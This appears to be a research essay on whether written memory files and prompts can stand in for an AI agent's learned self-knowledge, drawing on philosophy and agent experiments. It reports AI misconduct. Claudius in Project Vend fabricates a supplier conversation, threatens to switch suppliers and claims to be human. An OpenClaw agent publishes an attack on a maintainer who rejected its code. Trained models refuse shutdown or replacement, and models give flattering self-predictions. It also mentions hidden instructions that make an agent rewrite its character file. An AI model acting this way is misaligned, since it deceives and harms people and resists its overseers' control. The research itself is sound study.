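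### Notes about the agent and notes about the world

Most of this evidence concerns notes about the world. The agents in the database experiment saved rules about the database, and the reference pages described contracts and company files. The *TEPA* experiments covered tools, user preferences and general facts. The location of the Pokémon Center was also a fact about the world.

The clearest false note an agent wrote about itself was Claude's record that it had finished with Mt. Moon. Fable 5's goals, plans and rules for using its memory were also about itself, but Anthropic didn't test them separately. In the database experiment, labels such as "checked" and "unconfirmed" described the agent's own work. They are among the most useful self-descriptions in any of these files, because the next session can use them to judge how far to trust the rest of the notes.

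The results for notes about the world may apply to some kinds of self-knowledge more than others. Notes about progress are probably the easiest to correct, since the agent can look at what it has produced. Claude, for example, could have checked its position against a map and discovered that it had not crossed the mountain.

A false note about an ability may be much harder to correct. Suppose an agent writes that it can't convert dates reliably, after two failures caused by a faulty tool. If it then passes every table with dates to a colleague, it will never see evidence that the note is wrong, just as the models in the contract experiment learned nothing from the contracts they declined. A note that exaggerates an ability is easier to correct, because the agent keeps attempting the work and failing, as long as something other than the agent checks the results.

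The environment gives an agent almost no way to check its notes about commitments. If the agent wrongly notes that it may copy the billing table starting Tuesday instead of Wednesday, nothing on either server will reveal the mistake. The agent would have to ask the finance manager or read the log of Monday's conversation. Dreaming might find the mistake, and might even recover a promise that the agent forgot to write down, but only if the company has kept the log.

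## What happens when the text and the trained model disagree about what the agent is?

Even when the model can read a true, current sentence about the agent, that sentence may not change what the agent says or does, because the model has already learned habits of describing itself. Most models learn in training to present themselves as an AI assistant, and many tend to say that they remember nothing from earlier conversations. On Tuesday the migration agent may have Monday's notes in its prompt and still tell the finance manager that it has no memory of Monday.

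On the available evidence, models readily follow text about their name, role and character. They are more likely to resist a statement that they persist across sessions, or to accept it at first and give it up when a user argues against it.

### The habits a model brings to the prompt

A language model first learns to predict text by and about all kinds of people, so it can play many characters. Developers then train it to answer as one particular character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly this second stage fixes the character. They prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity as they answered 240 questions in each role. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant.

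When the role was close to that default, such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically took on the work but still said they were language models. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to adopt the role completely. Emotional disclosures and probing questions about the model's own workings also moved the models away from their default character, without any such push, while coding and other bounded tasks kept them in it. The migration agent should therefore be fairly stable while it copies tables, and less stable if someone questions it at length about what it really is.

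A model's trained self-description may be inaccurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured nine kinds of behaviour in twelve models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) and asked each model to predict how often it would behave that way in different situations. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never drop a correct exam answer in any subject when a user objected, but it did, and more often in some subjects than in others.

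| What the model had to go on | Average correlation between prediction and behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own measured results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0 means that the predictions could not tell situations apart, and 1 would be perfect. The models mostly had a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, and asking them about themselves made their predictions more flattering but no more accurate. They forecast harmful behaviours at rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. An agent that trusts its trained self-description over a correct record of its conduct will therefore often be wrong.

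### The shopkeeper in a blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. On March 31 the agent, which staff called Claudius, invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, the company that did the physical work. When a real employee pointed out that there was no Sarah, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

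The prompt did identify the agent as software, with the words "You are a digital agent" and an explanation that humans at Andon Labs could do physical tasks for it. But this is the seventh of eight entries in the published excerpt. The first describes the agent as the owner of a vending machine, and others give it a name, an email address and a home office. Most of these details would suit a human shopkeeper better than a program.

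This makes it an odd example of training overriding text, because the assistant training and the sentence in the prompt both implied that Claudius was an AI, and it claimed to be a person anyway. If training was responsible, it was probably the earlier stage, in which the model was trained on text about many shop owners with bodies and clothes. The role in the prompt may have led the model to draw on that text. Anthropic says that it doesn't know what triggered the episode, and that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, the agent was told it was using email when it was using the chat service Slack.

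The true sentence in the prompt doesn't seem to have ended the episode either. When staff objected that it couldn't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this to the staff and went back to work as normal, so the false note apparently influenced its view of what it was more than the accurate prompt had.

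### Denying a memory that is in the prompt

In August 2026, a developer reported on a forum that an AI system they run, which has long-term memory, had denied remembering something its scaffold had just shown it. On August 16, the developer had told the system about finishing a course on AI safety. Six days later, the developer mentioned the course again and added that the system might not know about it. The prompt included the developer's earlier sentence in a block labelled as relevant memories, but the system replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of earlier conversations.

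This is one person's observation of a single reply. The developer searched 88 logged calls that contained memories and found no other denial of this kind, though the search could have missed some. The model may have overlooked the block at the end of a long prompt, or it may not treat reading supplied text as remembering. Most likely, though, the developer's remark prompted a stock phrase. About twenty hours later, the same system mentioned its retrieved memories without being asked.

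Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, has tested such denials more systematically. It wants its agents to treat past sessions as their own experience and to regard themselves as the same agent when the underlying model changes. It wrote 17 rules based on these and similar principles. In each test, a second model played a user who spent up to 20 turns trying to persuade the agent to abandon one of the rules, and a third model judged whether the agent had broken it. Each agent had a written persona, memories, and past conversations that it could search. Letta ran every test with and without a system prompt reinforcing the agent's lasting identity.

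In the test about changing models, the simulated user was an administrator who had supposedly just moved the agent from, say, GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. The administrator asked whether the agent felt like a new entity and encouraged it to start fresh. Letta doesn't describe replacing any models during the test, so the results concern how an agent responds to news of a swap. We can't tell from them whether a different model would read the same persona and memories differently.

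Without the reinforcing prompt, the agents were especially likely to deny that they continued from one model to the next, or that they existed beyond the conversation. Claude Opus 4.7, which broke the rules least often overall, said that when the conversation ended "nothing of me ... persists". With the prompt, every model followed the rules more often, and the rule about continuity across models was among those with the largest improvement. GPT-5.5 broke more rules than GPT-5.4 without the prompt but fewer with it, so the newer model's self-description depended more on the text. But agents often gave the answers Letta wanted at first, then returned to their usual ones after several turns of argument.

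Some of these responses are hard to count as failures. One Opus 4.7 agent eventually denied that it had written its memories during real conversations with the user, and it was right, because Letta had supplied them for the test. The remark that nothing persists is also fair if "me" means only the running process, though it is false if "me" includes the files.

Letta argues that an agent that expects to end with the conversation has no stake in honouring its commitments. That's a reasonable worry, but the tests measured what agents said about themselves under pressure, not whether they kept promises. The migration agent could insist that Monday's agent was somebody else and still leave the billing table alone because its instructions say so.

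### A single line about the name

Models follow a written identity much more readily when training has not settled what they are. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) queried GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API, where no system prompt states the model's name. When they asked each model which version of Claude it was, both answered Claude 2.0.

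The researchers then added one line to the system prompt, giving either the model's true name or a rival's. They showed the model good words such as "peace" and bad ones such as "war", and asked it to write one of the two names after each. The percentages below are the share of words for which it favoured its true name, by putting that name after a good word or the rival's after a bad one.

| Model and comparison | Prompt gives the true name | Prompt gives the rival's name |
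|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT or Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: GPT or Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini or GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini or Claude | 90% | 12% |

With no name in the prompt, GPT-4o favoured GPT at about the rate expected by chance (51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini). The line naming the model also affected its advice, though less. When the prompt named it ChatGPT, it rated a job applicant who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When the prompt falsely named it Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. Telling the models to be neutral barely reduced these preferences, which Lehr and colleagues take as evidence that the models weren't merely role-playing. That seems too strong, since a model could play a biased character without recognising the bias.

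In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues used prompts to change what models take themselves to be, such as their weights, the current conversation, the model family or a lasting character. According to Hao and Ho, the team tested these identities on a task designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that developers don't want. The team argues that changing what a model identifies with can affect its behaviour as much as changing its goals.

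Douglas and colleagues also tested whether models keep a prompted identity when offered alternatives. They gave each of 13 models an identity and asked it to rate a list of possible replacements. Models given one of six detailed identities preferred to keep it in 75 to 96% of trials, depending on the identity. Models whose prompt gave only their name and called them an AI assistant preferred to switch 84% of the time. But the prompt did not always override trained leanings. GPT-5.2 never chose to keep an identity that equated it with all its running copies.

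In a statistical breakdown of the ratings, the identity in the prompt accounted for 15 to 55% of the variation, depending on the model, and the general appeal of the identity on offer accounted for 22 to 55%. The prompt mattered most for o3 and Grok 4.1, and general appeal mattered most for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max. In a related test, models strongly disliked a self-contradictory identity, rating it −1.72 on a scale from −2 to 2. These ratings are opinions about identities and may not predict how well a model keeps to one during days of work.

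### A character file and a hostile blog post

Scott Shambaugh describes a case from real use in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and in February 2026 he rejected a small code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026).

The agent's anonymous operator later published its SOUL.md. The file kept parts of OpenClaw's template, but where the template says "You're becoming someone", this version said the agent was important and a "scientific programming God". It told the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech, not stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole.

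The file can explain the tone of the attack, since an agent that follows it might treat a rejection as bullying and respond in public. It explains much less about why the agent attacked this time. The same file contained the one rule against bad behaviour, and Shambaugh knows of no other attack by the agent. The operator had also told the agent to blog often, and usually told it to answer comments without asking first. Those instructions may have mattered as much as the character described in the file, because if the agent had needed approval for each post, it could have written the attack without publishing it.

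It's also unclear who wrote the file. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person, while others read like AI text, and OpenClaw's template invites the agent to edit it. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as the agent. Even if the agent acted alone, the operator had been switching it between models from several companies, so outsiders can't tell which trained model was reading the file. To find out how much the file contributed, someone would have to give each model the same rejection many times, with this file and with the standard one.

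If the agent did rewrite its own character, the file may partly reflect what its models had learned in training. Models differ in what they keep when they edit such text. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had several models rewrite their own prompts. In one set of 18 runs, a prompt written by Claude Opus 4.5 still opened with "You are Claude", but Gemini replaced its identity with a named persona every time.

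### The same kind of statement in the weights

Hao and Ho trained five self-conceptions into each of five models. Besides proposing to end the feature that a model identified with, they asked the models whether an exact copy running elsewhere was the same individual. They also proposed shutting the model down, deleting its weights, and giving its work either to such a copy or to an unrelated model.

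| Trained to identify with | Reported rise in refusals to end that feature | Rise over untrained models, averaged from the per-model results | Calls an exact copy itself | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 45 points | 18 points | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | 52 points | 32 points | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| The model family | 27 points | 43 points | 39% | 74% | 28% |
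| Its goal | 8 points | 0 points | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 24 points | −6 points | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Nothing (untrained) | – | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |

The two columns of rises should match, because Hao and Ho describe the reported figures as changes from the untrained models. But the figures fit the paper's per-model results much better as differences from the models that learned the other four self-conceptions. They are still good evidence that the training was specific, because each group protected its own feature more than the other groups did. But only three of the five groups became more protective than the untrained models. The untrained models already refused 97% of proposals to replace their preferences, which left almost no room for a rise. The untrained baseline is also not very reliable, because one of the five models declined to answer most of these questions.

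The answers about copies follow the definitions closely. A model that identifies with its weights mostly accepts deletion if the same weights survive elsewhere, and refuses if they don't. A model that identifies with the running process refuses in both cases. That refusal could be a nuisance for the migration company, which closes the session every evening.

The system prompts in these tests described the model only as a helpful assistant or as an AI system in a production service, so nothing in the tests contradicted the training. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a trained self-description when the text leaves open what the agent is. It doesn't show what would happen if the prompt told a model trained to identify with its weights that it was its running process. The choices were also hypothetical, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

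### When text overrides training

The developer who reported the denied memory also ran an exploratory test on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which suggests why the outcome varies. Adding a record to the prompt moved the model's answer towards that record in 273 of 300 cases. But the answer changed only when this push was stronger than the model's existing leaning the other way. If *t* is the push from the text and *b* is the trained leaning against it, the model follows the text when

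*t* > *b*.

A text with a push of 4 would change the answer if the model's leaning were 3, but not if it were 6. In a follow-up covering eight written rules, the record did not change the model's behavior on two, both on matters where the model already had a position.

One small model is weak evidence, but the rule fits the larger experiments. GPT-4o barely leaned toward any answer about which company's model it was, so one line of text was enough to determine what it said. Models do lean against saying that they persist, and Letta's prompt often overcame this at first. But the simulated user's arguments were also text, and they accumulated with each turn, so by the end both the training and most of the conversation went against the prompt.

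A trained self-description might survive such arguments better. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Open Character Training*. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, such as sarcastic, loving or poetic. A larger model answered questions with these statements in its prompt, and they trained three small models to prefer its answers to their own. The small models then trained on 12,000 of their own reflections and conversations in character. Prompts meant to break the character worked less well on these models than on models given their character by a system prompt.

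That result is about how a model speaks. It may not apply to what a model thinks it is, or to whether it believes it will be there on Wednesday. None of these experiments compared putting a statement about the agent's nature in a prompt with training a model on the same statement. Researchers could do so by prompting untrained models with Hao and Ho's definitions and giving them the same decisions to make as the trained models. If they then had a user argue against the definition for 20 turns, as Letta did, they could also measure how much longer the trained models hold to it than the prompted ones.

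## Is reading about yourself the same as knowing yourself?

Before a model can accept or resist a sentence such as "You are the migration agent", it has to treat the sentence as being about itself. People can fail to do this, even when they are reading a true and detailed description of themselves. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what such a reader is missing, and since the 1990s about whether a notebook can be part of someone's memory. Their arguments suggest that text can supply nearly everything an agent needs to know about itself, but that something outside the text has to connect it to the reader. Some language models seem to have learned a simple version of that connection.

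### A notebook and a library

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and where he writes down what he learns. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who has the same brain but wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so he and Otto have different beliefs, and the difference lies in their notebooks rather than their brains.

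In *Frege on Demonstratives*, Perry (1977) imagines Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac wandering the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and believes both. He still won't know who or where he is until he can think "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "This place is aisle five, floor six".

Otto knows that the notebook he is reading is his own. Lingens has far more information about himself than Otto's notebook contains, but he can't use it because he doesn't know that the book he is reading is about him.

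### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper whose torn sack was making the mess. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter. Finally he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart.

John Perry had believed all along that someone was making a mess. If he had seen himself in a mirror, mistaken the reflection for another shopper and thought "He is making a mess", he would have had a true belief about himself, but he would have walked faster to catch the other shopper he thought he saw. Even believing "John Perry is making a mess" would have made him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry". The same is true of any other description of him, so Perry calls "I" an essential indexical. An indexical is a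 word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when.

Making a description longer doesn't ensure that readers recognize themselves or their surroundings in it. Two lost campers can accept every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them. Perry concludes that people's actions depend on both which fact they believe and how they think of it. Two hikers who each think "A bear is about to attack me" believe different things, but both curl up. If they instead both believe that the bear will attack the first hiker, the first curls up and the second runs for help.

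The migration agent could make the shopper's mistake. If it reads in a log that "the migration agent is filling the disk with temporary files", it might look for the program responsible without realizing that it is that program.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that indexicals have this special importance. In their 2013 book, quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, they call the entire topic "an illusion". They argue that people often fail to recognise somebody under a second name, and that the shopper's mistake is just another case of this. That may be right, but an agent that knows itself only by name still needs something to connect the name to its own actions.

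That connection may not require an inner word for "I". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) says critics misread him as claiming that it does. When he sees a mug of beer on the table, he learns that it is in front of him and reaches for it with his own arm. His eyes and arm belong to the same body, so he doesn't need to work out whose beer it is.

### What makes a model take "you" as itself?

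The agent's loop provides a similar connection, because the scaffold runs the commands of the same model that read the prompt. So a counter showing "$112 left" works without the word "you", as long as the context window shows no balance but the agent's own. Perry (2023) describes an amnesiac, Elwood, who knows nothing of his past but knows that he is hungry and that his own arms will move when he decides to eat. An agent starting a new session is in a roughly similar position. It has working tools but knows nothing of its past until it reads about it.

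This is no longer enough once the context window contains text about several agents, such as reports from helpers with budgets of their own, because the model then has to tell which statements are about it. Chat models learn in training that a system prompt beginning "You are..." describes the character they should answer as, and they may apply this lesson too readily. In Perry's example, a man named Heimson believes he is the philosopher David Hume. His thought "I wrote the *Treatise*" is false, although the same sentence would be true if Hume thought it. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake when one line in its prompt told it that it was Gemini.

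In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for something inside models that could mark text as the model's own. Chat software labels each message as coming from the assistant (the model's own role), the user or the system. The researchers put the same neutral text under each label and compared the models' internal activity. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activity under the assistant label was clearly different from the activity under the other two.

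They also asked the models who had written the message. Seven models claimed messages with the assistant label at least 10 percentage points more often than other messages, and all seven had the internal mark. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with 77% probability for its own messages and at most 7% for the rest.

The researchers then edited the mark in six models. When they replaced it with the values for a user's message, the models labeled their own messages as theirs at most 7% of the time. When they added it to a user's message, the models labeled that message as theirs more often, though in some cases only slightly. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits hadn't simply impaired them overall.

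The mark also affected what some models did. In a guessing game, the writer of one message announced that they would choose the secret number. A model should wait for guesses if it wrote that message and guess if the user did. In the models that could play the game properly, editing the mark shifted their role in the predicted direction.

This is good evidence that some models represent certain messages as their own and use that representation. The mark therefore counts as a self-model, but a very small one that covers only who wrote a message, not budgets, abilities or promises. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture don't have the mark, so it comes from training rather than the design of the network. Li and colleagues suspect that training in agent scaffolds produces it, but they haven't tested this.

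The blogger anotherpanacea, in *What "I" Means, Technically*, claims that most language models, including GPT models, have no internal pointer to "this instance of me". Li and colleagues' experiment suggests this is too sweeping, since two open GPT models recognised their own messages. But twelve of the 25 models had no mark for their own messages, and the experiment tested whether models could tell who wrote a message, not whom it describes. Nobody has yet shown how a model connects "You are the migration agent" to itself.

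The mark may not help much with memory files either. It depends on a message's label, regardless of who wrote the text. Hermes puts the agent's notes in the system prompt, so they are probably marked as someone else's, and the model has to infer from a heading such as "your personal notes" that they are its own.

### Otto's conditions and the memory file

Clark and Chalmers give four features that make Otto's notebook part of his memory. The notebook is a constant in his life, its contents are easily available, he trusts them automatically, and he consciously accepted them when he wrote them down.

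The notebook counts as a constant because Otto rarely acts without checking it when it is relevant. Hermes's notes meet this condition because the scaffold loads them in every session. A folder that the agent has to open may not. In Anthropic's database experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering much more often than Sonnet 4.6 did. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, the folder was much closer to being part of Sonnet 5's memory than part of Sonnet 4.6's.

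*Memory in the Loop* (2026) turns easy availability into an engineering test. A store can serve as an agent's working memory if using it is fast compared with a step of reasoning, and it does serve as one once the loop is set up to consult it. The paper accepts a store inside the agent's own process, which responds in about 100 microseconds, but treats one across a network, which takes about 110 milliseconds, as an external tool. That seems stricter than Clark and Chalmers intended. They count pressing a button to rotate a Tetris piece as part of thinking, although it takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with a second to rotate the piece mentally. Whether the agent gets the right note matters more than speed. The puzzle-solving agent would fail this condition however fast its store was, because its scaffold usually left out the right rule.

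Careful developers deliberately break the condition of automatic trust, as LangChain does when it warns the model that its memory may be wrong. They have good reason to, because an agent that trusts a false note is in Twin Otto's position, as Claude was with its note about Mt. Moon. People sometimes doubt their memories too, so a warning doesn't disqualify the memory file, but it does make the file less like Otto's notebook.

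Otto also has no good way to check whether his trust is justified. A review of the essay collection *Extended Epistemology* explains that he can't use the notebook to confirm its own reliability, and that his memory is too unreliable to check it against. The migration agent is better off because it can query both servers.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether conscious acceptance in the past is necessary. Schwengerer, in *Extending Introspection*, points out that without this condition, the difference between remembering something and relearning it may disappear. If the acceptance needn't be conscious, a note that the agent saved on Monday can meet the condition, but a character file that the user wrote or a line that the operations manager added overnight can't. The agent learns those facts when it reads them, even if they look like memories.

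A short file therefore comes close to Otto's notebook if the agent wrote it, the scaffold always loads it and the agent normally trusts it. If Clark and Chalmers are right, such a file is already the agent's memory of itself. Text could then replace much of a learned self-model, provided the text was accurate and the agent used it well.

### Three objections

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind confuses what affects a mind with what is part of it. A thermostat depends on the air in the room, but the air isn't part of the thermostat. Clark and Chalmers can reply that they count the notebook because of the role it regularly plays, not just because it influences Otto. A guidebook he consulted once would influence him too, but they would be much less likely to credit him with a lasting belief on that basis.

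Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning of their own, unlike marks on paper, which have meaning only because people interpret them. It is unclear whether this applies to neural networks, but Zhou and colleagues make a similar practical distinction between the scaffold, which can store facts, keep them current and select the relevant ones, and the model, which interprets them. If Adams and Aizawa are right, the file is only an input, and an agent knows what is in it only while the model is reading it. A written self-description could still produce the right behaviour, but the model would have to put the facts together again each time it read the file.

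Kim Sterelny objects that other people may be able to alter or fake what is in a shared space, so a sensible person stays on guard when relying on it, which is seldom necessary with one's own memory. Clark and Chalmers answer that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility doesn't stop her from having beliefs.

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, notes that an attacker can steer an OpenClaw agent into rewriting its character file by hiding instructions in text the agent reads. Sterelny's point is therefore a stronger objection to memory files than to Otto's notebook. If he is right, text can safely replace learned self-knowledge only where someone controls who may change the text.

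Richard Moran's 2001 book raises a different problem by arguing that people don't normally learn their own beliefs by observing themselves. As Schwengerer summarises the idea, you can find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. If someone asks whether you think the migration will finish on time, you look at the schedule, not at a record of what you said last week. Moran applies the same idea to intentions, using Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit. When the gambler returns to the gaming table, he finds that yesterday's resolution is only a fact about the past unless he makes it again.

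The migration agent's note about the billing table could be like that resolution. The agent could treat it as evidence about what it will probably do, or it could decide to keep the promise. The finance manager is relying on it to decide. *SOUL.md*, an essay signed by Clawd, an OpenClaw agent, quotes a message to future sessions from the agent's character file: "I wrote this but I won't remember writing it." The message adds that the words are still the agent's own. On Moran's view, an earlier session can't make the words a later session's own, because the later session has to adopt them itself.

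This objection applies to only some of what's in the file, since an agent can't find out how much money it has left by making a decision. If Moran is right, text can replace a learned self-model for balances and history, but it can only remind the agent of its promises. The tendency to act on the reminder would have to come from the model.

### When the notebook is about its owner

Otto's entry is about a museum, whereas an agent's notes may be about the agent. In *Extended Self-Knowledge*, Carter and Pritchard (2018) change the example so that the notebook's owner, Otto*, also writes down his own beliefs, feelings and desires. This seems unlike ordinary self-knowledge, because Otto* has to read the notebook to learn what he feels, and anyone else could learn it the same way. If a lot depended on the answer, people would check the notebook instead of taking his word. Carter and Pritchard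 nevertheless conclude that such cases extend self-knowledge rather than undermine it.

Schwengerer asks a similar question about the original Otto. Suppose Otto looks up the museum and says "I believe it is on 53rd Street". A bystander reading over his shoulder would know just as reliably that Otto believes this. Otto has the notebook with him more often, but Schwengerer doesn't count that as a real privilege. He still considers Otto's method reliable because, if the notebook really is part of Otto's memory, finding an entry in it is enough to show that he has the belief.

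But that guarantee covers only what Otto believes, and his belief could be false if the museum has moved. Similarly, if the migration agent reads in its notes that the customer table is done, it can correctly report that it believes so, even though the rows may not match. It is also useful that a bystander can read the notes as easily as the agent can, because the operations manager needs to be able to check what the agent believes about itself.

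Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* applies this debate to language models and is more sceptical. People who feel hungry don't have to work out who is hungry. Zakharova argues that the question of whom a judgement is about does arise for models, because they judge themselves from text that anyone could read. In an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, a model wrote a passage and then estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Zakharova objects that it could have done the same with a passage by another model, and suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than text by other models.

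The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that some models can distinguish their own messages from others with identical text. They rely on a label that the software attaches. Because the software could attach that label to someone else's words, a model can still be wrong about whether a message is its own.

Zakharova also argues that a chat history can't create a lasting subject, just as a detailed diary can't bring a fictional character to life. That may be true, but the company doesn't need to settle that question to run a migration, only to make sure that Tuesday's session acts properly on Monday's notes.

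Lewis asks whether a system can recognise that it is operating in an environment, describe its own design and limits, draw conclusions about its state from that description, and act on those conclusions. This avoids the question of whether the system has a self. A thermometer that only sends a reading of 45°C does none of these things. It would do all four if it inferred that sunlight couldn't explain such a reading on a winter night, queried the smoke detector and then protected its casing.

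Lewis looked for these abilities in posts from the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. People could pose as agents there, so Lewis used timing to identify automated accounts. One agent, Dominus, posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. In it, Dominus accurately wrote that its memory reset each session and that its continuity came from files. The site was too new to be in any model's training data, so what agents wrote about their situation must have come from text they had read. These are selected examples, and OpenClaw's template files encourage agents to reflect on who they are. Still, the examples show that an agent can describe itself correctly from files alone.

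### Two copies and one file

Suppose the company starts a second copy of the agent at noon on Tuesday. Copy A takes nine of the remaining tables and copy B takes eight. Both read and write the same memory file, and each takes "I" in it to mean itself.

The philosopher David Kaplan's account of indexicals, which Perry uses, shows what goes wrong. The meaning of a sentence with "I" in it is a rule that gives different statements in different contexts:

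statement = rule(who is speaking, when).

If the reader takes the speaker's place, the words in the file stay the same and the statement changes.

| Line in the shared file | When A reads it | When B reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "I may not delete anything on the old server" | True | True |
| "I am copying the suppliers table" (written by A) | True | False |
| "I have $112 left" | True only if B spends nothing | True only if A spends nothing |
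| "I promised to leave billing alone until Wednesday" | Depends on whether A counts as Monday's agent | Depends on whether B counts as Monday's agent |

B might resume work on the suppliers table and overwrite what A has done. Each copy could also plan to spend $112, for a total of $224. Both would be reading the file correctly, and the original notes could all have been true.

A single agent can have the same trouble over time. In Perry's example, Rip Van Winkle sleeps for twenty years and wakes up still believing he is a young man. A note that reads "I am copying the suppliers table" will be just as out of date if the agent finds it on Wednesday.

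Names and times solve part of the problem. "Copy A started the suppliers table at 12:10 on Tuesday" stays true no matter who reads it or when. But A can use that line only if it knows that it is copy A, just as Perry would have had to know that he was John Perry. "You are copy A" can't go in the shared file, because it would be false for B. The scaffold has to put each copy's name in that copy's own prompt, which should be easy, since the scaffold started both copies and can tell them apart.

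General rules can keep the word "you" if they apply to every copy. The promise needs more care, because a copy might regard Monday's agent as somebody else. The models that Hao and Ho trained to identify with their running process probably would. The company could instead write "No copy may touch the billing table before Wednesday", which applies to both copies whether or not either thinks it made the promise.

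## Do the separate pieces have to be in view at the same time?

Suppose the migration agent's files correctly state what it promised, what it may spend and which tables remain. If the scaffold shows the model the promise at one step and the list of tables at the next, the agent may start copying the billing table without ever seeing both at once. Perrier and Bennett give a formal account of how an agent can answer every question about itself correctly and still act on partial information. Experiments on similar tasks suggest that the problem is real. They also show that models often break rules that are in the prompt, so including every piece there is only part of the solution.

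### Somewhere in the stretch, or all at one step

Perrier and Bennett describe an agent at any moment by its scaffold state,

s = (C, M, π, D),

where C is the text in the context window, M is the contents of the memory store, π is a list of on/off settings, and D is the set of documents the scaffold has retrieved for the model. Each model call, search, tool call or memory write is a step that can change the state.

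They split the agent's identity into pieces, such as its name, role, goals and constraints, and translate each piece into a condition that can be checked in the state. For example, "the agent protects privacy" might become "a privacy rule is in the context window". A piece is active at a step if its condition holds in a way that can affect the model's next output. Going by the paper's example, a piece that is only in the memory store isn't active, although the paper's formal definition would allow it to count.

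Now take several consecutive steps. The pieces *occur* in that stretch if each is active at some step, not necessarily the same one. They are *co-instantiated* if all of them are active together at one step or more. Writing ◇p for "p is active at some step in the stretch", the theorem is that

◇(p and q) implies ◇p and ◇q, but ◇p and ◇q does not imply ◇(p and q).

The first half holds because a step where both pieces are active is a step where each is active. The second half holds because, in a stretch of two steps, p can be active only at the first and q only at the second, so each occurs but they are never active together. In the migration, p could be the promise about billing and q the list of remaining tables.

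Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that this is a standard fact of modal logic, but they add a warning about tests. If the manager asks the agent what it promised, and then which tables are left, the scaffold may fetch the right note for each question, so two correct answers don't show that the agent had both notes when it chose its next table.

They define two scores over a set of stretches from an agent's run:

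weak persistence = share of stretches in which every piece occurs

strong persistence = share of stretches in which all pieces are co-instantiated.

The strong score can't exceed the weak one, but it can be far lower. If one piece is active only at even-numbered steps and another only at odd-numbered steps, every stretch of two or more steps contains both. The weak score is then 1 and the strong score is 0.

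### Ten pieces, each present 90% of the time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has ten pieces of self-description, and each is active at 90% of steps, independently of the others. The chance that a given piece is missing from five steps in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so an examiner who asked about the pieces one by one would almost always get the right answer. But the chance that all ten are active at the step where the agent makes a decision is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

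| Length of stretch | Weak score | Strong score | All ten active at the deciding step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 steps | 90% | 58% | 35% |
| 5 steps | 99.99% | 88% | 35% |
| 10 steps | Almost 100% | 99% | 35% |

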